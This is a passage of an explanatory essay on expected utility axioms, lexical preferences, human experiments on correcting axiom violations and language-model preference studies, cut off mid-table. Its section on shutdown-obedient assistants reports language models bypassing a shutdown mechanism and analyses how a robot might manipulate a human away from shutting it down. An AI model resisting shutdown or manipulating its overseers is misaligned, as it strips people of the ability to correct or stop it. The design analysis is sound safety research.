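All these agents know the chances they face, but a dislike of uncertainty can also lead people to break axioms of expected utility when they don't know the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats imprecise probabilities as a separate challenge to expected utility. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for black, but would rather win it for black or yellow than for red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second that black is more likely than red, so no set of probabilities fits both. People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know (30 in 90 for red, and 60 in 90 for black or yellow). Economists call this *ambiguity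 aversion*, and researchers have since looked for it in a language model. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't cover the urn, but the preferences break the corresponding axiom in Savage's theory, the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, changing that amount equally for both shouldn't change which bet a person prefers. The two choices here differ only in that a yellow ball pays nothing on both bets in the first and $100 on both in the second. Gustafsson argues that the money pump with the coin flip also works against these preferences.

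## An agent that puts one good above any amount of another

An agent can satisfy the other three axioms and still break continuity. Suppose it cares about safety and money, and would never give up any safety for any amount of money. Such preferences are called *lexical* or lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way: by the first letter, and by the second only if the first letters match. Write each outcome as a pair, with its safety value first and its money value second:

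- A = (1, 1), safe and with money
- B = (1, 0), safe and without money
- C = (0, 0), neither

The agent compares lotteries by their average safety, and looks at average money only if there is a tie. It therefore prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and the mixture pA + (1 − p)C. The mixture averages p in both safety and money, while B averages 1 in safety and 0 in money. For any p below 1, even 0.999999, B is safer, so the agent prefers B. If p is 1, the mixture is A, which the agent prefers to B. No value of p makes the agent indifferent, so its preferences violate continuity.

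The other axioms hold. The agent can compare any two pairs of numbers, and dictionary order is transitive. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences between their averages but doesn't change which lottery the agent prefers.

### A list of utilities

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without continuity. An ordered list of expected utilities takes the place of the single number. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the result for lotteries over n outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁ to u_K, with K less than n, such that

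L ≽ M if and only if (E(u₁, L), …, E(u_K, L)) ≥ (E(u₁, M), …, E(u_K, M)),

where ≥ compares the first entries and moves on to the next only after a tie. If K is 1, this is ordinary expected utility. For the agent above, u₁ gives 1 to A and B and 0 to C, while u₂ gives 1 to A and 0 to the others.

One proof builds the list one level at a time. Whenever the agent prefers L to M, the proof subtracts M's probabilities from L's. By independence, any mixture of two such differences is also an improvement, so the differences form a convex cone that excludes zero. The cone therefore lies on one side of some hyperplane through zero, possibly touching it, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives u₁. Differences that lie on the hyperplane are ties under u₁, and repeating the construction with only those gives u₂. Each round removes at least one dimension, and lotteries over n outcomes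 have n − 1 dimensions, so there are at most n − 1 levels.

Hausner's own axioms, as the decision theorist Nakamura describes them, allow an infinite list. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas drop completeness as well in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (2017), so their result covers an agent with both lexical priorities and preferential gaps.

No way of assigning a single number to each lottery could reproduce the agent's ranking, even if the numbers weren't expected values. For each probability p of being safe between 0 and 1, the agent prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, so the numbers for these two lotteries would mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different values of p couldn't overlap, because the agent always prefers the safer lotteries. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contained, which is impossible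 because there are more values of p than there are fractions.

The economist John Chipman used such lists to describe investors. One investor first minimises the chance of ruin and then, among portfolios with the same chance of ruin, maximises expected wealth. In Blume and colleagues' version, u₁ is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else, and u₂ is the investor's wealth, with −1 for ruin. Changing the −1 to −1,000 would make no difference, because the investor consults u₂ only when the chances of ruin are equal. Another investor first maximises the chance of reaching some target wealth and then maximises ordinary expected utility. Chipman offered this to explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets, which serve the first aim, and insurance, which can serve the second.

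### When money stops mattering

Suppose the investor who fears ruin can choose between a bond that earns $20 and a fund that earns $1 million but adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. She chooses the bond, and would still choose it if the fund earned $1 billion.

An agent that puts safety above any amount of another good has a problem if nearly everything it does shifts the risk slightly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above every other instruction. If someone asks it to take the car and fetch a coffee, it may refuse, because driving always carries some chance of killing a person. If staying at home carries some risk too, the robot has to find whichever option has the smallest risk. The coffee matters only if two options tie exactly,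 which almost never happens in practice. The robot then behaves like an agent that cares only about safety, and such an agent can satisfy all four axioms.

One way to handle this is to let the utility function cover only what matters most in a given setting. A forum essay, *VNM expected utility theory*, interprets VNM indifference as not caring enough about a difference to sacrifice any chance of something more important. On this view, a person could use one utility function for choosing a surgeon and another for choosing an ice cream. This works only if her choice of ice cream has no effect at all on her chance of survival, so it fails if she has to cross a busy road to reach one of the shops.

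People will cross a road for $10 despite the small risk of being killed, so few of them can have lexical preferences of this kind. But that doesn't show that rationality requires continuity. The economist Marcel Richter suggested that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour.

### Paying for almost nothing

Gustafsson tries to defend continuity with what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose the agent holds a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise. A dealer offers to exchange it for a guaranteed (1, 0.5), which is A less half a unit of money. The agent accepts because the exchange removes the risk of getting C. It would pay the same half unit if q were 0.99 or 0.999999999, although in the second case it would almost certainly have got A anyway.

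The same agent can also lose money when it has no safety to protect. Suppose it holds (0, 1), and the dealer offers it a one-in-a-billion chance of safety for half a unit of money. The agent pays and will almost certainly get nothing in return. Gustafsson proposes that it is irrational to knowingly pay a fixed amount for a change when the chance that it makes any difference can be as small as you like. He accepts that this may be less plausible than the principle behind his other arguments, which forbids paying for what one could have kept for free. This argument also assumes completeness, transitivity and independence.

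The lexical agent takes its loss by trading away a lottery that might have left it unsafe, and it prefers what it gets in return, whereas the coffee drinker ends up with something she likes less than the cup she could have kept. Because the lexical agent's ranking is transitive, no series of such trades can bring it back to where it started with less money. It usually turns out to have paid for nothing, as do people who insure houses that never burn down.

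What is unusual is the price. Compare an agent that satisfies the axioms and values its life at $10 million, whatever the risk:

| Risk of death removed | Most that agent would pay | Most the lexical agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | everything it has |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | everything it has |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 cent | everything it has |

A dealer could sell the lexical agent one small reduction in risk after another. Suppose the agent faces a one-in-a-million risk and can halve whatever risk remains for $100. After 20 halvings it has spent $2,000, the risk is about one in a trillion, and it would still buy another. The other agent would decline even the first halving, because that reduction is worth only $5 to it.

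The lexical agent can reply that safety is infinitely more important to it than money. Gustafsson answers that it should then be willing to pay any finite amount for any increase in the chance of safety, however small, which he considers fanatical. He describes the preference correctly but doesn't show that the agent does badly by its own standards. The argument against cyclic preferences is stronger because it does show this about the cyclic agent.

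### An assistant that obeys first

Benavoli and colleagues want to build a lexical order into AI assistants so that no task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models bypassed a shutdown mechanism to keep working after being warned that they would be shut down before finishing a series of tasks. The assistants Benavoli and colleagues propose would strictly prefer to do as they are told, unlike Thornley's agents, which have no preference about when they shut down.

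In their model, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. Each act is a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about its task. The human's instruction is also 1 or 0. The robot can leave things as they are, block a shutdown, cause one, or refer the decision back to her. Benavoli and colleagues set three requirements:

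- If she tells it to shut down, blocking the shutdown is never its best option.
- If she tells it to keep running, causing a shutdown is never its best option.
- Preferences about the task don't depend on whether the robot shuts down, and preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task.

By the third requirement, the robot's utility is a sum, with one term for shutdown and one for the task. Suppose the shutdown term ignores her instruction. To meet the first requirement, shutting down must then be worth more than running, by a margin that no task could make up. To meet the second, running must be worth more than shutting down by just as wide a margin. Both can't be true, so the term has to depend on what she said. The simplest version gives the robot a bonus γ for obeying:

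| Instruction | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | task value + γ | task value |
| Shut down | task value | task value + γ |

The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. Suppose it can gain up to 10 per task by disobeying, and the bonus, γ, is 15. It obeys when one task is at stake, but with two tasks it could gain 20, so it disobeys. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would give the robot no reason to do its task well, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8.

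A lexical order avoids both problems. The robot's utility becomes a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if it obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. No number of tasks can make up for disobeying, and the robot still picks the most valuable of the obedient acts.

This robot also avoids the coffee problem, because the first number depends on what it does, not on an uncertain result. Every obedient act scores exactly 1, so ties are normal, and the robot chooses between tied acts by how well they serve its task. Benavoli and colleagues say that this is why shutdown is easier to handle than a rule against killing. Other safeguards can deal with the effects of stopping, as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. But a real robot might not be certain of obeying. Any program it runs could slightly raise the chance of a crash that blocks the instruction.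 If it ranked its acts by the probability of obeying, it might do nothing except guard against such failures.

The model also assumes that the robot can't influence the human's instruction. If it could, it would score 1 for obeying either instruction, so the value of its tasks would decide which one it preferred. That would often give it a reason to talk the human out of shutting it down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave time out of the model, and they mention Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

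They also assume that the human makes mistakes only about tasks and never about whether she wants a shutdown. They don't expect a robot to learn the lexical order reliably from examples of her choices. If the examples left out her instructions, for instance, the robot would learn to favour running or shutting down, whichever she had chosen more often. They would therefore build in the first level and have the robot learn only the second, but they don't say how to do this in a working system.

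### Thresholds and large weights

An agent might instead ignore very small differences in risk. Suppose it chooses by money whenever two risks differ by less than one in a million, and otherwise by safety:

| Option | Risk of death | Money |
|---|---|---|
| X | none | $0 |
| Y | 0.8 in a million | $100 |
| Z | 1.6 in a million | $200 |

It prefers Y to X and Z to Y because each switch offers more money, but it prefers X to Z because X is safer. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so the coffee drinker's money pump works on the agent. The attempt to restore continuity has exposed it to a guaranteed loss that the lexical agent could not suffer.

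A fixed limit avoids the circle. The agent could treat any risk of up to one in a million as acceptable and choose between acceptable options by average payout. This rule breaks independence. Suppose L pays $100 with a risk of two in a million, and M pays nothing and has no risk. The agent prefers M, because L is over the limit. But a coin flip between L and M has a risk of only one in a million and pays $50 on average, so the agent prefers the flip to M. If it can choose again after the coin lands on L, it will want to switch to M, much as the agent in Allais's tree abandons its plan. If the limit applies to each act separately, a thousand acts at the limit also carry a total risk of about one in a thousand.

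An agent that gives safety a large but finite weight satisfies all four axioms. Suppose its utility is a million times its safety value plus its money value. It is then indifferent between B and the mixture of A and C when the chance of C is about one in a million. For any finite set of lotteries, a large enough weight gives the same choices as the lexical order, because the smallest difference in safety then outweighs the largest difference in money. An observer who sees only finitely many choices therefore cannot prove that an agent breaks continuity. But a weight that large also makes the agent turn down huge gains to avoid tiny risks. To prevent this, someone has to choose a smaller weight, which means deciding how much risk to accept for a given gain.

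One could limit the value of the robot's tasks instead of raising the bonus. If its tasks add up to s, let them contribute s/(1 + |s|) to its utility. This preserves the order of the totals but always stays between −1 and 1, so a bonus of 2 outweighs any number of tasks. An assistant can therefore always obey in the model without a lexical order. However, each further task adds less once the robot has done many, and the limit also changes which risks the robot will take with its work. And if the robot isn't sure whether an act counts as disobedience, it will accept a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying for any gain above 0.000002 on the new scale. A larger bonus raises that figure, but only a lexical order rules out the trade altogether.

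## People who are shown their own violations

In 1952 Maurice Allais put his two choices to Leonard Savage, who gave the common answers, which Savage's own theory rules out. On reflection Savage changed his mind, and in 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error". He accepted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but thought they could be in a subtler sense. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) turns this idea into a definition of a mistake. Someone breaks an axiom by mistake if she would stop once she understood both the axiom and what her choices imply, and intentionally if she understands both and stands by her choices.

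Allais expected sensible people to stand by their choices. Mongin (2019) writes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his example as an argument about what a rational person would do, and spoke of an "experimental definition of rationality". Allais picked people he already considered rational, mostly decision theorists, and questioned them. Later experimenters used ordinary people and gave them a chance to reflect.

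In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people two written answers to problems like Allais's, supposedly from earlier participants, one defending the axiom and the other defending taking the sure prize. He then interviewed each person, and many moved towards the axiom. But it's hard to tell whether an interviewer is explaining an argument or pressing it, so in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dropped the interview. Their 29 participants chose, read arguments for and against the axiom, and chose again. Seventeen gave Allais's answers the second time.

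In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky had different people rate the arguments before making any choices. The participants' ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly followed the axiom. Mongin notes that Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

The choices in both experiments were hypothetical. Economists S. J. Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse have since repeated the first experiment on a larger scale with real payoffs. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites Humphrey and Kruse's studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that people keep violating independence after reading Savage's case for it.

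### Choosing an axiom for pay

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge the axioms before seeing any lotteries. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, 18 rules drawn as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, the participant decided whether the rule would determine her choice or she would choose for herself. Suppose a dice roll later selected the transitivity rule for payment, and she chose A over B and B over C. If she had accepted the rule, she would automatically get A rather than C and receive whatever A paid. If she had declined it, she would choose between A and C herself.

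Six of the rules were axioms in a broad sense. Another six were "control axioms", each the opposite of one of the first six. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires choosing C over A, which completes a circle like the coffee drinker's. The last six were meaningless fillers that made the pairs harder to spot.

| Rule | What it requires | Wanted it | Wanted its opposite | Broke it at least once, of those who wanted it |
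|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating each amount | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Consistency | Answer the same question the same way every time | 85% | 5% | 46% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from three options, still choose it when one of the others goes | 83% | 12% | 38% |
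| Independence | Don't let a part shared by two lotteries affect the choice | 83% | 14% | 75% |
| Branch independence | Don't change your choice if a different shared part replaces the old one | 82% | 15% | 24% |

Only two of these six rules, transitivity and independence, are von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility and prefers more money to less will follow all six, except possibly when options tie.

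The participants then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck selected because similar ones had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. In one problem, a participant might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 from a list that also contained a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. The $7 option is plainly worse than the $10 one. If she switched to the 40 per cent chance of $6 once the $7 option was removed, she broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The violation rates in the table depend on how hard and how often each rule was tested, so they don't show which rule people find hardest to follow. The study tested dominance four times, for instance, and branch independence once.

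People who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it in 30 per cent of the tests, compared with 24 per cent for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her lottery choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of her original or revised decisions could determine her payment. The experiment presented conflicts with the opposite rules in the same way.

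| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
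| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices and still broke the rule, or changed both.)

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed the choices 79 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom otherwise. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they changed their choices to fit it 36 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but they warn against generalising from lotteries chosen to provoke violations.

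People's responses differed widely between the rules that the totals combine. They usually corrected themselves when they had given different answers to the same question, but such answers fail the repeat test and don't show a settled preference that breaks an axiom. When their choices conflicted with independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about, they changed nothing in nearly half of the cases.

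Some people may have left conflicts unresolved just because they were tired. They left 31 per cent unresolved the first time they had to reconsider a given rule and 40 per cent the last time. That increase could be due to chance, but the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent in another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1 and people therefore had more conflicts to review.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, of whom 75 per cent wanted the rule and 25 per cent wanted its opposite. This time people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent as well. So much of the revision for independence may come from people's readiness to follow whatever rule they are shown. Careful thinkers did not favour the axiom. People who scored above average on puzzles with tempting wrong answers changed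 their choices in 27 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent, compared with 36 and 17 per cent for those who scored below average.

### The result rule by rule

Bayle and colleagues reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. The original tests treated all the choices as independent, although each participant made many of them, and the tests also gave more weight to rules with more questions. Bayle and colleagues then corrected for these problems as far as they could and analyzed each rule separately.

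For all six rules, people still preferred the axiom to its opposite, and those who wanted the axiom still broke it about as often as those who didn't. But they were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. (The original method adds branch independence.)

For some of the other rules, there are too few conflicts to show much either way. Only seven involved the opposite of consistency, and eight the opposite of branch independence. But the online experiment produced 216 conflicts with the opposite of independence, and people again revised at about the same rate for independence and its opposite.

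Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans, having published their plan of analysis in advance:

| Irrelevant alternatives | Original laboratory study | New online study |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Wanted its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of violations corrected to fit the axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations corrected to fit its opposite | 17% | 7% |

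The new study confirms that people revise their choices more readily to follow the axiom than to follow its opposite, but it also shows that the size of this effect can vary a lot. On average, people who wanted to follow the axiom but broke it left about four-fifths of their violations uncorrected. At least 29 per cent of participants accepted both the axiom and its opposite, which suggests that many hadn't understood the rules or weren't paying attention. The laboratory figures are also uncertain, because they come from only 35 people who broke the axiom and 13 who broke its opposite.

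Bayle and colleagues suggest that results differed between the rules because people can recognise a violation only if the rule is simple enough. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved lotteries made by mixing other lotteries, and people may not see how those rules apply to their choices even after reading the explanation. Bayle and colleagues also say that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. But people have to understand an axiom to reject it, and in the online data they conformed to independence and to its opposite equally often, which looks more like confusion. Humphrey and Kruse's results are better evidence of rejection, because their participants read an argument about their own choices and didn't have to work out how a general rule applied.

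### Intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and got nearly the opposite result (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026). Their main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn, who considered four rules and made 20 lottery choices, including two tests of each rule. The experiment had no opposite rules or fillers.

They also chose lotteries that might give a person a reason to break the rules. In this one, the columns show the chance of each event and what each lottery then pays:

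| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so dominance requires choosing the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. The regret rule that squares each difference, which produced a circle among the three dice bets, favours the second lottery. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second lottery.

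At the end, each participant reviewed all her choices for each rule together, whether or not they broke it and whether or not she had wanted it. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up wanting the rule and no longer breaking it, and intentional if she ends up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. They count other combinations as unclear, including when a person still wants a rule and still breaks it, which made up 37 per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts.

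| Rule | Wanted it at the start | Broke it at least once | Intentional share of clear violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Four rules and 237 people gave 948 patterns of behaviour to classify. In 59 per cent, the person never broke the rule, and another 16 per cent were unclear. The remaining quarter were clear violations, and nearly 70 per cent of those were intentional.

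Herweg and colleagues then classified the people themselves. They classified just under half of the 237 participants, leaving out anyone whose pattern was unclear or who had broken one rule by mistake and another intentionally. Of those classified, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke at least one and treated every violation as a mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one and did so intentionally each time. These groups make up about 11, 11 and 23 per cent of all participants, so a sizeable minority, not a majority, consistently stood by their violations.

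Even that may be too high, because Herweg and colleagues would classify a person's violation as intentional if she declined a rule at the start, broke it and then clicked through the review without changing anything. To count as having made a mistake, she would have had to open the final screen and change her choices. The researchers reply to the concern that fatigue could explain their result by noting that people changed their minds about the rule in 29 per cent of the intentional patterns, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. But in the other 71 per cent, the person had declined the rule from the start, and nothing in her behaviour shows whether she thought about it again.

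Someone may also decline a rule she agrees with. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that if she expects to follow the rule anyway, she gains little by letting it choose for her.

### Why the answers differ

The two experiments overlap less than the names of the rules suggest. Herweg and colleagues did not test irrelevant alternatives, a rule for which people often revised their choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Nielsen and Rehbeck also use "consistency" to mean giving the same answer to a repeated question, while Herweg and colleagues' Bonn experiment used it to mean treating two lotteries alike if they gave the same chances of the same amounts, even if those amounts came up in different events. A person who cares about regret has a reason to break the second principle but not the first.

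The findings differ most on branch independence. Allais's two choices test this rule directly, because they differ only in whether tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million or nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that 82 per cent of people wanted to follow the rule and that nobody gave it up after breaking it, but they had only one test of it and 22 conflicts between the rule and people's choices. In the Bonn study, 40 per cent wanted to follow it, and almost all the clear violations were intentional.

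Differences in how the studies presented the axioms probably explain some of that gap. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball have criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for showing the axioms alongside nonsensical rules, which may make the axioms look better than they would alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also spoke of "rules" and told people that their choices were inconsistent with those rules, while Herweg and colleagues called each axiom a "choice assistant" and told people only what it would have chosen. Herweg and colleagues' diagrams came with more precise conditions, which may have made the axioms seem less obvious.

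Nielsen and Rehbeck answer the charge that they pressed people to be consistent by pointing to the opposite rules, which they presented with the same wording and so with the same pressure. Few people accepted those rules, and those who did were less likely to revise their choices to fit. This is a good reply for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but not for independence, because people were about equally likely to revise their choices to fit independence and its opposite.

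Much of the rest of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at revisions by people who had wanted the rule. This excludes anyone who rejected an axiom from the start and then broke it, and Humphrey and Kruse object that such people are among the most likely to break it intentionally. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13 per cent for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 62.5 per cent for branch independence. Under this restriction, people are counted on either side only if they act, by dropping the rule or changing their choices. This makes the comparison between those two groups fairer, though it leaves out the people most opposed to the axioms.

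Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's amounts in order without showing which amounts come up together. Nobody broke dominance, because the better lottery was now obvious. But the intentional share of clear violations stayed high for the other rules, at 83 per cent for transitivity, 71 per cent for consistency and 87 per cent for branch independence.

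The figure for consistency is hard to interpret, because a violation counted as "intentional" need not come from a preference that breaks an axiom. In this format, the two lottery pairs in each test of consistency were identical, so anyone who broke the rule had given two different answers to the same question. Regret can't explain that, because the screen no longer showed people what they would have won with the other lottery. Yet most of the clear violations counted as intentional. Some people may have wanted to spread their bets over the two questions. Others may have had no preference between the lotteries and so seen nothing to correct.

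In a survey about saving for retirement, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people to make what was in effect the same decision in different forms, for example with the risks combined into one lottery or spread over two stages. They then showed people where their answers differed and let them reconsider, without showing them any rule. On average, people revised their answers towards what independence implies, which suggests that people will move towards the axioms even without having endorsed one first. But they had given different answers to two descriptions of the same decision, which many people would be glad to correct, whereas someone who gives Allais's answers is choosing between lotteries with different chances.

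### Whose preference a revision reveals

When Savage changed his answers, he may have discovered what he had preferred all along. Or he may have really preferred Allais's pattern at first and then acquired a new preference from thinking about his theory. His new answers would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which happened.

Nielsen and Rehbeck give more authority to the later choice because the person knows more when she makes it. This is most convincing when she had missed something about the options. If she chose the second of the two regret lotteries because she hadn't worked out the total chances, she may realize when she sees them that she got less of what she wanted. But someone who gives Allais's answers may already understand the prizes and the chances. She then learns only that her choices break a rule she liked in the abstract, and she still has to decide whether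 the rule or the choices matter more to her.

A person may also keep both the rule and the choice that breaks it. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck cite, argue that it is natural for people to accept a rule in general and still side with their own judgement in a particular case. Some of the people who left a conflict in place may have reasoned this way, while others may have been tired or confused, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to ask each person to explain the rule in her own words before she revises, and to ask her some weeks later whether she stands by her decision.

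Someone who wants to follow an axiom still has to decide which of her choices to change. A person who prefers Allais's sure million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second can satisfy independence by taking the riskier option both times or the safer option both times. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could help clients by imposing expected utility on their savings. The adviser would need to know which way each client would revise, because one change means taking more risk and the other means taking less. In their online study, people who gave up their own choices to follow the axiom had to pick one of the sets of choices consistent with it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck don't analyse whether the revised choices were more cautious, because they had picked the lotteries to provoke violations, not to measure attitudes to risk.

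## Language models asked for their preferences

An experimenter can put the same choice to a language model thousands of times, whereas a person would get tired of reconsidering it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, then draws one according to those probabilities. If a prompt offers two options labelled A and B and asks for a single letter, the experimenter can record how often each letter comes up.

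### One noisy utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models for their preferences among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

They then fitted a utility function with noise to each model's choices. In their version, outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). Whenever the outcome comes up, the model's utility for it is a fresh draw from a bell curve with that average and spread. The probability of choosing x over y is

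Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is ahead by 1 on average and both spreads are 1, the model picks x about 76 per cent of the time. This is a single-utility noise model in which some outcomes are noisier than others.

A single utility function better accounted for the choices of models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge, and those choices also contained fewer cycles. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models acquire coherent value systems as they get larger.

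Other studies have also found few cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose, so the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 mostly chose transitively, and that only the versions trained to hold conversations and follow instructions violated transitivity. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found near-perfect transitivity in twelve models that chose between investments.

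### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues' prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so no model could answer that it had no preference. Suppose a model has a preferential gap between a pet parrot and a kayak, and picks each half the time. The fitted utilities for the two are then equal, as they would be if the model were indifferent. The small-improvement test would distinguish the gap from indifference, but only if the list of outcomes also included a slightly better version of the parrot or the kayak, such as a parrot with a bag of birdseed.

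Two measures of completeness used for language models don't test the completeness axiom. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, and larger models were more decisive. But an indifferent agent isn't decisive, even though its preferences are complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be decisive if it settles them by habit, for instance by picking the shorter description. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered.

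When GPT-4o had no clear favourite between two outcomes, it often chose "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a prompt forces a choice, and they show that a utility function fits better once they average over both orders of the outcomes. This is good evidence that the models had no firm preference between those outcomes, but the models would have answered the same way if they had gaps in their preferences instead of being indifferent.

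Offering a neutral answer helps only partly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to choices about which nationality's lives to save. GPT-4o took it every time. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. A difference of 0.7 in b therefore becomes a tenfold ratio if a is 0.3, so a large ratio may only mean that the number of lives had little effect on the model's choices. The neutral answers also don't settle whether GPT-4o was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. Testing that would require adding a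 life to one side and asking again.

### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran something close to that test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by changing one feature. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. A model that chose the seven versions, from worst to best, 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time would fail because the rate falls at the fifth version.

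The table gives the share of curves that never decrease and the share with a statistically clear trend. With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Never dips, reasoning off | Never dips, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
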